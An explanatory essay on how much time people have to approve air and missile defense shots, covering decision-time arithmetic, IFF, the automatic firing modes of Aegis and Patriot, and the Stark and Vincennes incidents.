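# Human approval of air and missile defense engagements when time is short

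## How an engagement is decided and how much time a person has

Air and missile defense means finding aircraft, missiles and drones that threaten a ship, a city or troops, and destroying them before they arrive. Defenders find the threat by radar, track it by computer and usually destroy it with a guided missile called an interceptor. Most of the public record on how people and computers share this work concerns two American systems, Aegis and Patriot. Aegis runs the radars and weapons of the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers, and Patriot is the US Army's mobile missile battery. Both can fire without a person approving the individual shot, because some attacks arrive faster than a person can decide.

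Air defense systems have shot down the wrong aircraft both with and without human approval. In 1988 the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes approved a shot that brought down an Iranian airliner. In 2003 a Patriot battery destroyed a US Navy jet although nobody had decided to fire at it. A remedy for one of these failures may not prevent the other, because better judgment cannot stop a shot that nobody is asked to approve, and requiring approval does not stop a person from approving a shot on bad information.

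### From first echo to intercept

An engagement runs from the decision to fire a weapon at one target to the intercept. Several steps come before it. *An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development* (Whitely, 2001) gives the order of events in a fictional night attack on three US amphibious ships in the Gulf. The ships carry the Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS), which ties together the radars, decoys and short-range weapons of ships that lack Aegis. Engineers wrote the story to explain requirements, so everything in it works.

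The radar detects an object by its echo. People contribute beforehand, through intelligence that an attack is likely and by choosing where to search. Waves, weather and enemy jamming can all produce false echoes, so a computer joins successive echoes into a track, which is the system's running record of one object, with its position, speed, altitude and label. According to *SSDS Mk 2 Combat System Integration* (Thomas, Bailey and colleagues, 2001), many surveillance radars usually require four contacts in seven looks before the system shows a track. Requiring three in five is quicker, but it produces more false tracks unless the surroundings are calm. An experienced operator can also become suspicious of a track that does not move as a real object would.

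Software then has to determine what the object is (classification) and whose it is (identification). A computer can correctly classify a track as a jet fighter without establishing that it belongs to an ally. To classify an object, the machine compares its speed, altitude and path with those typical of an aircraft or a missile. In Whitely's story, an aircraft leaves the stream of commercial traffic, and its label changes from "unknown, assumed friendly" to "unknown, assumed hostile", then to "positive hostile" once the sensors detect missiles separating from it. A person can add knowledge from outside the machine, such as a flight schedule or word that a friendly patrol is on its way home. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, also describes the human contribution as outside information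 and context.

The next step is to decide whether to fire under the rules of engagement, the standing orders on when a unit may do so. The computer ranks the threats and recommends a weapon. A person can consider whether the shot makes sense, given who else is flying nearby. If the decision is to fire, the computer selects a launcher and loads the target data into the interceptor, which steers itself or takes guidance from the ship or battery after launch. A Patriot operator can still abort the missile in flight. Finally, the sensors check whether the target is gone, and the crew or the computer decides whether to shoot again. In Whitely's fight, which lasts under five minutes, the officers authorize shots at first, but by the end the system fires by itself under rules they entered earlier in the evening.

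### The radio question

A radar echo does not show whose aircraft it came from, so defenders use identification friend or foe (IFF). An interrogator on the ground or on a ship transmits a radio query, and a transponder on the aircraft answers with a code. Civil aircraft answer air traffic control in much the same way. Armada International's *Who Goes There* (2017) describes Mode 5, NATO's newer military standard, as essentially an encrypted version of the civil Mode S.

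A correct military reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly. The lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because the transponder may have broken, the crew may have switched it off or loaded the wrong code, or the query may never have reached the aircraft. The IFF article on Fandom calls the name a misnomer for this reason.

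How strongly a failure to reply to an identification request suggests that an aircraft is hostile depends on what else is flying. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 aircraft pass, of which 20 are hostile. None of the hostile aircraft reply, and 5% of the 980 harmless ones also fail to. Of the 69 aircraft that don't reply, 49 are harmless. If airliners had left the airspace, a failure to reply would be much stronger evidence that an aircraft was hostile.

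Crews therefore combine IFF with other evidence. *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*, a report from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), lists IFF as one component of identification on both Patriot and Aegis. Some of the other evidence can be strong. *Who Goes There: Friend or Foe?*, a 1993 study for the US Congress, gives the example of a fighter that long-range surveillance has tracked since takeoff from an enemy airfield.

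### What happens if nobody acts

The simplest way to tell who controls the shot is to ask what the system does if the operator does nothing. If it holds its fire until a person authorizes the engagement, that person is in the loop. If it fires unless someone stops it, the person is on the loop. On Patriot, these arrangements correspond to the semi-automatic and automatic modes. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a set of student slides from MIT, uses another common pair of names, management by consent and management by exception.

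One chapter of Williams and Scharre's *Autonomous Systems*, a volume for NATO policymakers, reproduces a finer, ten-level scale by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank from 1978. At one level the computer gives the person a limited time to object before it acts, and at the next it acts first and informs the person afterwards. In air defense, the difference between these two levels can be a matter of seconds.

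A person on the loop has often made the real decision earlier, by setting a rule. *Integrated Ship Defense* (Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey, 2001) gives an example for SSDS. The rule authorizes the system to fire two short-range missiles automatically at air tracks from radar that move at 500 knots or more. Its identification threshold is "unknown", so a track need not have been identified as hostile. Operators could also have set limits on altitude and on how close the track would pass to the ship, but the example leaves those fields open.

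A person in the loop has authority over an engagement but may not have looked at the evidence, understood it or had time to do either. US military policy has long required "positive human control" of such weapons, but according to Hawley, nobody has clearly defined the phrase. He found officials satisfied that they had met the requirement with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". He also argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever mode it is set to. This is his own judgment, though few people have watched the system for as long.

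Three terms from research on automation describe the person's role and how it goes wrong. Supervisory control is the job of monitoring a machine that does the work. Hawley thinks people are very poor at it because they must stay alert through long uneventful stretches and understand the situation well enough to step in at the right moment. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without the checks one would otherwise make. A long run of correct outputs encourages it, and it can affect even an operator who has full authority over every shot. Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about what state an automated system is in, and so about what an action will cause. For example, an operator who wrongly thinks the battery is in semi-automatic mode may leave a doubtful track alone, expecting nothing to happen, and the battery then fires at it.

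### The time budget

Decision time is the time left for a person to judge after detection, classification, launch and interceptor flight have taken their share. For a threat that flies straight at the defender at constant speed:

*decision time = (detection range − intercept range) / threat speed − intercept range / interceptor speed − classification time − launch time*

The time a person has to decide is the time the threat takes to fly from the point where the radar detects it to the point where the defender means to destroy it, minus the time needed for classification, launch and the interceptor's flight. In an illustrative case that describes no particular system, the radar detects the missile at 27 km, the planned intercept is at 6 km, the interceptor averages 900 m/s, classification takes 15 seconds and launch takes 10 seconds.

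| | Threat at 300 m/s | Threat at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Flight from detection to intercept point | 70 s | 23.3 s |
| Interceptor flight | −6.7 s | −6.7 s |
| Classification | −15 s | −15 s |
| Launch | −10 s | −10 s |
| **Decision time** | **about 38 s** | **about −8 s** |

Against the slower missile, the crew has 38 seconds, enough for a radio call or a question to another ship. Against the faster one, it would have to launch eight seconds before it could, so nobody can approve that shot individually, however good the crew. Improving one element does not solve the problem. Even an interceptor of infinite speed would leave the crew nearly two seconds short. Cutting classification from 15 seconds to 5 would leave less than two seconds to think. Letting the missile come within 2 km would add about half a second, and *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats* (Ousborne, 1993) warns that intercepts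 at very short range risk hitting the ship with debris. To give the crew 38 seconds against the fast missile, the radar would have to detect it at 69 km, but a missile that skims the waves stays hidden below the horizon until it is much nearer.

Prengaman and colleagues, the engineers who built SSDS, put the horizon for such a missile at about 10 nautical miles (18.5 km) and its speed at half a nautical mile per second, which gives 20 seconds from first sight to impact. By their figures, a manual decision typically takes 15 seconds, leaving only 5 for the rest of the engagement. They concluded that a ship cannot keep a person in the loop against this threat.

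The formula also overstates decision time, because it assumes a single shot. If each shot succeeds with probability *p*, and the shots are independent, *M* shots destroy one missile with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*. At *p* = 0.8 that is 80% for one shot and 99.2% for three. With three shots at each of two missiles, the chance of destroying both is 98.4%. Prengaman and colleagues held that a ship typically needs three engagements per threat, counting decoys and guns as well as missiles. Leaving room for extra shots reduces the time a person has to decide. In the 300 m/s case, a crew that wants to see the result of one shot before firing another has to plan its first intercept farther out, say at 12 km. Decision time then drops from 38 seconds to 12, and the crew has about three seconds after the first intercept attempt to judge whether the shot missed.

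Ballistic missiles in theory give longer warning. Bertuccelli, working from open sources, lists flight times of three to four minutes for one type of Iraqi missile and six to seven for another. He allows 20 seconds to detect the launch, 10 to 60 for the crew to verify and identify the target, and 20 to prepare the interceptor. Hawley, who is better placed to know, nonetheless considers ballistic missile engagements too complex and too short for a person to take part directly. CBS News reported that American destroyer crews in the Red Sea, where Houthi forces have fired ballistic missiles and drones at ships, often have only seconds to decide whether to engage and with what weapon.

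When the decision time is negative, a person has to make the decision earlier. Mark Roorda, a Dutch marine and legal scholar, argues in another chapter of Williams and Scharre's volume that the decision to scrutinize is the one after which people can no longer influence the violent effects. For a weapon that finds and attacks tanks by itself, he says this is the decision to launch it. By the same reasoning, for a crew facing the 900 m/s missile, it is the decision to switch on automatic mode and approve the rule, which may come hours before there is a target.

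### Two errors

A defender can fire on a friend or a civilian, or fail to fire on an attacker. An old radar manual on ibiblio quotes the US Navy's War Instructions on both errors: through poor training and coordination, "friends lose their lives or the enemy is permitted to escape."

Delay usually lowers the chance of firing on something that is not a threat and raises the chance of failing to stop a real one. Each further radar contact makes it less likely that the track is false, and each further minute gives a pilot time to answer a warning. But a missile flying at 900 m/s comes 900 m closer every second, until no interceptor can reach it in time. Delay helps only if it brings new information. An operator who spends ten more seconds looking at the same wrong label has less time to act and is no better informed.

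Prengaman and colleagues quantify this trade-off for SSDS by listing how often each action may acceptably happen by mistake, relative to a classified base rate of once in *x* hours. The system may wrongly recommend a shot to a person once in *x* hours, but under normal automatic rules it may wrongly fire a self-defense missile only once in 100*x* hours. Accepting a hundred times as many false recommendations as false automatic launches makes sense only if the person rejects nearly all of the bad recommendations. An operator with automation bias removes that protection. For quick-reaction automatic fire, where there is no time to gather more evidence, the designers accepted a wrongful launch once in *x* hours without a person's approval.

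People do not weigh the two errors equally. Bertuccelli compared a missed ballistic missile, which might kill thousands, with a mistaken shot at a friendly aircraft, which would kill fewer than ten. He suggested that this difference might be why crews stayed in automatic mode even when they knew their radar showed false targets, but he did not test the idea. Fear of hitting one's own side also restricts tactics. *Who Goes There*, a 1993 study, identifies it as the main limit on tactics when fighters and defensive missiles are used together in the same area.

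SSDS lets a ship's officers decide in advance how to balance the risk of firing falsely against the risk of firing too late. Its rules include a setting for how good a track must be before the system acts, with values such as "Normal" and "Sensitive". An officer who expects a heavy attack can select "Sensitive", which lets the system fire earlier but slightly raises the chance of a false shot. The system then applies that setting to every track that fits the rule, including ones the officer did not anticipate.

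## The 1970s to 1987: automatic firing is built into Aegis and Patriot

US Navy officers began writing firing rules in advance with Aegis, which the Navy developed during the 1970s and fielded in 1983, before it had the Ship Self-Defense System. Patriot, which reached the US Army in January 1984, could also fire by itself, but its officers could do little more than turn that ability on or off.

### The attacks the designers expected

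In the 1960s the Navy had several air defense missiles: Talos for long range, Terrier for medium range and Tartar for smaller ships. According to NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the Navy's ships, this mixture left gaps, and the Navy decided it needed one system to join its weapons, sensors and radars. That system had to survive a salvo, a group of anti-ship missiles that arrive close together. Singer (2009) writes in *In the Loop?* that the designers had in mind battles against Soviet bombers over the open North Atlantic.

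A chapter of a Navy training manual, *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS)*, puts the time from detecting an anti-ship missile to engaging it at under a minute. In a salvo, the crew would have to deal with several missiles in that time.

The Army expected a different attack, in which large numbers of Warsaw Pact aircraft would cross Central Europe at once. Hawley traces Patriot's automatic mode to the need to counter saturation attacks, which have more targets than people can handle one by one. His example is ballistic missiles, but Patriot could not engage those until the Army began adding a limited ability to do so in 1988. For its first four years, from 1984, the automatic mode could be used only against aircraft and winged missiles.

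### What a person does in each Aegis mode

A computer called Command and Decision controls how Aegis uses its radar and weapons. In the Navy's earlier shipboard system, the computer that kept the picture of all the tracks also ran some simple software for weighing possible actions. According to Defense Media Network's *Aegis Air Defense System at Thirty*, Aegis moved the weighing of actions to the separate Command and Decision computer, which applies "doctrine" to the picture. A doctrine statement in Aegis is a rule, entered in advance, that sets how the system treats certain tracks, whereas doctrine in ordinary military usage means general teaching about how to fight. Some statements don't involve weapons, such as those that filter out slow-flying seabirds, which could otherwise swamp the computer that keeps the tracks.

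Paul Scharre describes four Aegis weapons settings in *Army of None* (2018), his book on autonomous weapons. He visited the Navy's Aegis training center in Dahlgren, Virginia, where its commander, Captain Pete Galluch, had a crew fire at simulated targets in each setting.

In the manual setting, people move the engagement from one step to the next. *Multi-Agent Simulation of Human Behavior in Naval Air Defense* (Calfee and Rowe, 2004) describes the 11-person team on an Aegis cruiser that runs air defense for a carrier group. One sailor operates the radar. Another sends identification queries and, when ordered, radio warnings. A tactical action officer makes the main decisions, including what a contact is and whether to release weapons, and a missile supervisor fires when ordered. In the other settings, the computer does parts of this work, beginning with the firing solution, which is the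 set of calculations needed to put a missile on the target.

| Setting | What the computer does | What a person must do | Time to fire in the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Displays the track | Work out the firing solution, order the shot and press the button | Well under a minute |
| Semi-Auto | Prepares part of the firing solution | Finish the process and authorize the shot | Less than half the manual time |
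| Auto SM | Prepares more of the engagement | Take a positive action before the missile fires | Not given |
| Auto-Special | Fires at any track that meets the rule | Nothing, though a person can stop the engagement | A few heartbeats |

The "SM" in Auto SM stands for Standard Missile, the ship's main interceptor. The name is misleading because a person is still in the loop in this mode, and only Auto-Special puts the person on the loop.

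Human approval would take longer in a fight than it did in the simulator, where the sailors knew a target was coming, had nothing else to attend to and had no reason to doubt that it was hostile. Scharre timed the mechanics of a shot, which involved hardly any judgment. Even under these conditions, a manual shot could take too long against a sea-skimming missile, which is in sight for only about 20 seconds.

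Singer also counts four modes, but his are semi-automatic, automatic special, automatic and casualty. In semi-automatic, people work with the system to judge when to shoot and at what. In automatic special, people set priorities, such as bombers before fighters, and the computer decides how to carry them out. In automatic, the operators still receive data, but the system works without them. In casualty, the system does whatever it calculates will best keep the ship from being hit.

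The two accounts disagree most over automatic special. Singer places it below full automation, while Scharre treats it as the most automated setting. The Navy-side evidence favors Scharre. Calfee, a Navy lieutenant who consulted Aegis instructors for the simulation, and Rowe also describe Auto-Special as a mode in which the ship automatically engages a contact once it meets specifications that people have provided.

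Singer's casualty mode is harder to confirm. In Navy usage, "casualty" often means failed equipment. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for combat system manuals, requires them to cover the matching of threats to weapons "under casualty conditions". *Gunnery Officer*, a Navy course on a ship's gun system, describes "casualty configurations" that let sailors control the gun from a different station. Both are about keeping a weapon usable under abnormal conditions, and neither mentions a computer that takes over to save the ship. Singer may have mistaken a fallback arrangement for a firing mode, although the early software could have had a setting that these documents leave out. The specification lists the operating modes as manual, semiautomatic and automatic, which fits either account.

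### A doctrine statement at work

According to *Army of None*, a captain can assign different modes to different threats at the same time, for example Auto SM against aircraft and Auto-Special against cruise missiles, which give less warning. The Navy does not publish its doctrine statements, so the rule below is invented.

*Fire two interceptors automatically at any air track that is not labeled friendly, flies at 600 knots or more, is below 1,000 feet, is within 15 nautical miles, and will pass within 2 nautical miles of the ship if it holds its course.*

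| Track | Speed | Altitude | Distance | Will pass within | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast sea-skimming missile | 1,800 knots | 50 ft | 10 nm | 0 nm | Fires |
| Airliner after takeoff | 350 knots | 9,000 ft | 12 nm | 1 nm | Holds fire |
| Slower cruise missile | 500 knots | 50 ft | 8 nm | 0 nm | Holds fire |
| Friendly jet with a dead transponder | 620 knots | 800 ft | 14 nm | 1 nm | Fires |

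The rule handles the fast missile and the airliner correctly and makes one error of each kind on the other two tracks. Lowering the speed limit to 450 knots would catch the slower missile, but it would also expose every unlabeled jet flying low at 480 knots to automatic fire. A better fix is to add a second statement that puts tracks between 450 and 600 knots in Semi-Auto. The slower missile takes about 58 seconds to cover its last 8 miles, so a person has a chance to look at it and approve the shot.

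The friendly jet is harder to protect. The captain could exempt the corridor that friendly aircraft use to return to their carrier, but an attacker who learned of the corridor could use it too. The captain could also limit the rule to targets labeled "hostile", but a newly detected missile may not have that label yet. Under the rule as written, the jet's safety depends on somebody noticing it within a few seconds.

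### Who approves the rule, and the key that blocks it

Galluch told Scharre that work on the rules starts months before a ship deploys. A doctrine review board of the officers and senior enlisted sailors who work on Aegis considers the expected missions, the intelligence and the region. It recommends doctrine statements to the captain, who approves them. Only the captain may activate weapons doctrine, unless a written order delegates that authority to the tactical action officer on watch.

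The board sorts the statements into non-saturation doctrine, for times when the crew can examine each threat, and saturation doctrine, for attacks that would overwhelm the crew. Galluch would group the saturation statements so that one button activates them all. Because several statements can cover the same track, the crew also tests how they overlap.

On arrival in the region, the crew activates the statements with the weapons disabled and watches whether any local traffic would trigger them. This is a good way to find a rule that is too broad for ordinary conditions, but it can't show how a rule will treat a situation that doesn't occur during the test, such as the damaged jet above.

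The Fire Inhibit Switch, a key-operated hardware cutout, makes the test safe. With the key removed, or inserted and showing a red light, no voltage can reach the weapons, so they cannot fire, whatever the doctrine. Turning the key to green allows them to fire. During the Auto-Special demonstration, the tactical action officer left the key on red until the simulated threat appeared, turned it to green for the shot, and turned it back as soon as the missile had launched. In another run, the crew destroyed the missile in flight after the computer had fired it.

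Used this way, the key returns part of the decision to a person even in Auto-Special. But the officer who turns it does not approve a particular shot, because while the light is green the system can fire at every track that meets an active rule, including one that appears a second later. In a salvo, the officer would have to leave the key on green, and the crew would be fully on the loop.

Galluch said he had spent months at a time in the Gulf with no doctrine active, but with everything tested and ready. He is one experienced captain speaking for his own community, and he was describing the 2010s, after the Navy had decades to learn from its mistakes. Crews in the 1980s had the same basic concept of doctrine but may have been less careful with it.

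### Patriot inherits the logic of a nuclear defense

Patriot's semi-automatic mode was a modest step beyond Hawk, the Army missile system that preceded it, and gave operators more help from the computer in each engagement. Hawley calls the automatic mode a discontinuity. It was so different that he once asked an engineer at the main contractor where its engagement logic came from, and the engineer said the contractor's team had adapted it from Safeguard.

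Safeguard was the first American system for shooting down long-range ballistic missiles, and the Army operated it only briefly in the 1970s. It was meant to intercept the first missiles fired in a nuclear war at the edge of space. Once people authorized it to begin, the computer ran the battle more or less on its own. Hawley considers this reasonable for that mission, because an undefended nuclear strike would have been far worse than almost any mistake the computer could make.

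Patriot works lower down, in air that it shares with friendly and civil aircraft, so even a small error rate can cause many wrongful engagements. If a classification rule mistakes one harmless aircraft in 1,000 for a threat, and 10,000 harmless aircraft fly past in a week, it produces about ten false targets. At the edge of space during a nuclear attack, there would be almost no harmless aircraft for the same rule to misclassify. Hawley argues that the Army did not fully grasp this difference when it fielded Patriot and, as of 2017, still did not in some respects.

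He describes the automatic mode as close to all-or-none. An operator could turn it on or off, but once it was running there were few "decision leverage points" where a person could influence which tracks the system engaged and why. The operator could still stop an engagement that looked wrong, but only if they noticed the error in time, and they could do little beforehand to make such errors less likely.

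Hawley also found the engagement rules "brittle", meaning that they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. For example, a damaged friendly aircraft that flies fast and low toward the battery without answering queries may match an attacker on every point the computer checks. Only a person who had been told about the damaged aircraft would know that it was friendly.

Crews most need the automatic mode when an attack leaves them no time, but the same attack can also produce ambiguous evidence, which is when they most need human judgment. Better software can reduce this problem but not easily remove it.

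During Patriot's development, some people in the Army wanted automatic mode to be the normal way of operating. Hawley and his colleagues ran studies for the Army that supported the view that the mode did not suit ordinary air threats. The guidance that came with the system in 1984 told units not to use it at all. But the mode stayed in the system, partly because it was already available from Safeguard and partly because some Cold War situations might have called for it. Crews used automatic mode against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War.

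Hawley is the main public source for this history. He wrote it more than 30 years later, and he had warned against automatic mode and believed that events had proved him right. He learned of the link to Safeguard from a conversation with one engineer. His account of how the mode behaved is better supported, because he spent years studying the system with its crews.

### Approving the conditions instead of the shot

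An officer who turns on automatic fire in either system approves a description of a target instead of a single shot. This has advantages, because a review board has months to debate the description and test it against local traffic, while an officer approving a single shot may have ten seconds to decide with other people talking over the headset. But the board does not know which aircraft will be in the air on the day, so it cannot use the kind of outside information that would save the damaged jet. The officer on watch might get that information if there is time to ask.

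Even when people approve every shot, part of the decision is made earlier. Calfee and Rowe modeled how a cruiser's crew classifies aircraft, using scores that reflect expert advice and Navy practice. The simulated crew adds up points for factors such as course, speed, altitude and identification signals, and the label depends on the total and the threat level. An aircraft with a score of 460 is labeled neutral at threat level white, suspect at yellow and hostile at red. Whoever raises the threat level can therefore change the label of an aircraft that has done nothing new, before anyone considers firing at it.

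Aegis and Patriot differ most in who writes the conditions for automatic firing. An Aegis captain can set different rules for different kinds of threat, change them between the Western Pacific and the Persian Gulf, and activate them one at a time or in packages. *Army of None* reports that Patriot had only a handful of modes even in 2003, with rules that other people had written years earlier. Scharre concludes that automation in Aegis captures the intent of the captain, while in Patriot it captures the intent of the designers and testers. A Patriot officer who chose automatic mode was approving rules that the officer might not fully understand.

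Finer control is also harder to keep track of than Patriot's two modes. More rules mean more overlaps, and the crew has to remember which statements are active and whether the key is on red or green. A mistake about any of these is mode confusion. Scharre himself warns that people find it harder to predict what complex software will do.

A captain's control is also limited to the firing rules. Doctrine statements act on tracks that the radar, software and crew have already labeled, and they cannot correct a wrong label. Singer notes that the designers had prepared Aegis for the open ocean, not for skies crowded with civil aircraft. A captain who moved to a crowded area could narrow the firing rules, but the crew still identified aircraft using displays and procedures designed for the North Atlantic.

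### The case for firing without asking

The designers had a strong reason to let these systems fire by themselves. Suppose that eight missiles are due to hit a ship within the same minute, and that one officer needs 15 seconds to decide on each, the figure Prengaman and colleagues give for a typical manual decision. The officer has time to approve shots at only four missiles, so the other four will reach the ship however good its interceptors are. If the computer instead fires three interceptors at each of the eight missiles, and each interceptor has an independent 80% chance of success, the chance of destroying all eight is about 94%. That takes 24 interceptors in a minute, which is a generous assumption about what a ship can launch and guide.

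The officer could save time by ordering the crew to destroy everything coming from the north. But the officer would no longer approve each shot, just as with automatic fire, and the order would probably be a worse rule than the one a review board wrote and tested in advance.

Galluch told Scharre that manual control works well against one or two missiles. He then described a ship that is controlling fighters, exchanging fire with patrol boats and launching a helicopter while cruise missiles come in from several directions. About ten or twelve people have to handle all of this, and if they miss a missile, no one can approve firing at it.

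People also judge less well when they are tired or frightened. In Calfee and Rowe's simulation, going from one extreme of fatigue to the other changed the tactical action officer's error rate by 67% on average, but the time taken on each task by only 4%. The model's fatigue penalties came from interviews with experts, so real officers might not follow this pattern. If they do, a tired officer would answer almost as quickly as a rested one but be wrong much more often, and the team might not notice.

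The missiles that leave the least time to respond are also easier to identify, because few harmless objects fly at 1,800 knots, 50 feet above the sea, straight at a warship. An officer who studied such a track for another ten seconds would use up half of the warning and almost always reach the same answer as the computer, so requiring individual approval for this target prevents very few mistakes.

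Hawley, who extensively documented the dangers of Patriot's automatic mode, accepts this argument for large missile attacks, which he says clearly require a high level of automation. He also warns against operators who trust the system too little to let it operate as freely as it must. If a crew keeps interrupting the system during a salvo, missiles can get through and hit the defended site.

The argument for automatic fire is much weaker against aircraft than against missiles. A jet at 480 knots takes more than six minutes to cover 50 nautical miles, which leaves enough time for a radio warning and a call to another unit, and many of the aircraft in the sky will be friendly or civil. Calfee and Rowe describe Auto-Special as a way to reduce human error against missiles close to the ship, but they also think it would be dangerous to automate air defense completely, because conditions vary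 so much from place to place. An Aegis captain could set rules that allowed automatic fire at fast missiles close to the ship and required human approval for everything else. A Patriot officer in 1984 had only a two-position switch, with instructions to leave it on semi-automatic.

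## 1987 and 1988: the Stark, the Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi jet hit the USS Stark, an American frigate on patrol in the Persian Gulf, with anti-ship missiles and killed 37 of its crew. Iraq and Iran were at war and attacking each other's shipping, and the Iraqis struck the frigate by mistake. The Stark's crew did not fire in time. They knew an aircraft was there because an American radar plane had reported it, according to Dotterway's 1992 master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*.

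After the attack on the Stark, the US military told captains more clearly that they could fire first. Under the revised rules of engagement, a captain could act as soon as an aircraft or boat showed hostile intent, without waiting to be shot at. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, describes the change in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which contains Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry into the Vincennes shootdown and endorsements by Crowe and General George Crist, the regional commander. In September 1987 the United States also reissued a notice asking pilots to listen on the distress frequencies while over the Gulf and warning that an aircraft that did not answer and flew in a threatening way could be at risk.

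Ships still had to identify an aircraft positively before declaring it hostile, unless it committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. This exception was broad. A standing order for the region warned captains that a suicide attack would most likely come from a craft that seemed to be operating normally until the last moment, so flying like an airliner was not enough to show that an aircraft was harmless. Another local directive required crews to label every track that began in Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

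By letting captains fire on weaker evidence, the new rules made a repeat of the Stark less likely and a mistaken shot more likely.

### The fight with the gunboats

The USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser under Captain Will Rogers, reached the region in May 1988. Early on 3 July the American frigate Elmer Montgomery saw Iranian gunboats gathering near merchant ships at the western end of the Strait of Hormuz. Accounts differ on how the Vincennes came to join the frigate. Fogarty found that the commander of the destroyer squadron ordered the cruiser north at 04:12 GMT. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), by the head of the Navy's historical command, Rogers moved 50 miles off his assigned station as a precaution, and the squadron commander ordered him back.

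At 06:15 the crew of the Vincennes's helicopter reported that one of the gunboats had fired at them. They saw puffs of smoke about 100 yards away. Cox thinks the boat fired a short burst, probably as a warning. Rogers then took the ship toward the boats at high speed and crossed into Iranian territorial waters. Two of the boats turned toward the American ships. Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded the task force from Bahrain, agreed to let Rogers open fire, but Cox writes that Less did not know the ship was in Iranian waters. The Vincennes began firing at 06:43.

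### Seven minutes

At 06:47, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai with 290 people on board. The scheduled flight was 27 minutes late and left from an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The cruiser's radar picked up the Airbus over the runway, 47 nautical miles away. Its transponder was sending code 6760 in Mode III, an IFF mode that airliners use and military aircraft can also use. The sailor in charge of identification checked the airline schedule but did not find the flight. Cox attributes this to the darkness of the combat information center (the room from which the crew fights the ship), a time zone difference and the late departure.

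At 06:49, with the aircraft 40 miles away, the crew sent a warning on the military distress frequency. They began calling on the civil distress frequency a minute later.

At 06:50 the identification supervisor saw a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with the code 1100. The ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14 fighters used that code. He announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuit, and another crew member attached that label to the track on the large display. The officer who advised Rogers on air defense then reported an inbound F-14 to Less. Meanwhile, one of the ship's two main guns had jammed. Rogers first learned at about this time that the aircraft might be a threat.

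At 06:51 the aircraft was 28 miles away. The air defense adviser told Less that the Vincennes would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. Less agreed but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. One officer in the room said it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to show he had heard. The ship made a hard turn at 30 knots to keep its working gun on the boats, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks.

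At 06:52 the aircraft passed the 20-mile mark. Rogers held his fire because nobody had detected the radar signals that an attacking fighter might give off. He ordered the crew to point a fire-control radar at the aircraft, which would normally alarm a military pilot.

At 06:53 the aircraft was 16 miles away. At about 06:53:45 a petty officer who coordinated the tactical information began reporting over the voice circuit that it was descending. The ship's tapes show that it was above 11,400 feet and climbing.

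At 06:54:05 Rogers turned the firing key. Two missiles left the ship 17 seconds later and hit the Airbus 21 seconds after that, at 13,500 feet and eight miles from the ship, killing everyone on board. The pilot had just made a routine position report to air traffic control.

Crowe wrote that the aircraft was closing at five to six miles a minute and that Rogers had less than five minutes to decide. Rogers wanted to fire before it came much closer than ten miles, to leave room for another shot and stay outside the range of a Maverick missile. Fogarty estimated that about 3 minutes and 40 seconds passed between Rogers learning of the threat and making his decision. Crist thought the real window was under one minute, because Rogers was occupied with the gunboats until the aircraft was almost at ten miles. Crist's estimate is the closest to real decision time because it excludes the time Rogers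 spent on the gunboats.

Rogers held fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, which gave him about 100 more seconds to find out what it was. The main new information he received in that time was a false report that it was descending.

### The reply that came from somewhere else

The Airbus could not have sent the Mode II signal, because Airbus had never delivered an aircraft with a Mode II transponder. The explanation Fogarty found most likely depends on how the identification supervisor's equipment worked. The supervisor had a separate panel for sending queries and reading the replies. The panel accepted replies only from a certain distance, which the supervisor set by selecting a track. When the track moved, the accepted distance stayed the same until the supervisor changed it by hand.

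The supervisor selected Flight 655 as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. As the aircraft flew toward the ship, the panel remained set to receive signals from the airport. That day, layers of air over the water were carrying radio signals much farther than usual, an effect called ducting. A reply from a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could therefore have reached the ship and appeared on the panel as if it came from the airliner. Crist called this plausible and said that nobody could verify the source.

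Two checks at the time suggested that the aircraft was not an F-14. The main Aegis system was querying the tracks around the ship about once a minute, and it only ever received the civil code from Flight 655. The petty officer coordinating tactical information also queried the aircraft again after the F-14 report and got a Mode III reply. Neither result removed the F-14 label. Iranian military aircraft sometimes used the civil mode, so a civil reply did not prove that the aircraft was an airliner, and it did not contradict what the crew already believed.

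The F-14 label may have had a second source. Several sailors remembered hearing that F-14s had taken off and thought the report came from the ship's intelligence section. The section denied making it, but Fogarty believed it probably had. If so, the crew heard the same wrong identification twice within a few minutes, and the stray reply would have looked like confirmation.

### The descent that never happened

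Several members of the Vincennes crew were sure that Iran Air 655 had descended toward them. Tapes from the ship's computers show that it climbed steadily from takeoff to impact. American intelligence and the crew of the USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, confirmed the climb. The investigators could compare each sailor's memory with what the system had recorded when the aircraft was at the same distance.

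| Distance from the ship | Altitude on the tapes | Altitude that a crew member recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 miles | 8,400 ft | 12,000 ft |
| 22 miles | 9,200 ft | 10,300 ft |
| 15 miles | 11,000 ft | 7,700 ft |
| 10 miles | 12,950 ft | 7,800 ft |

The memories are too high at long distance and too low at short distance, so together they make a descent out of a climb.

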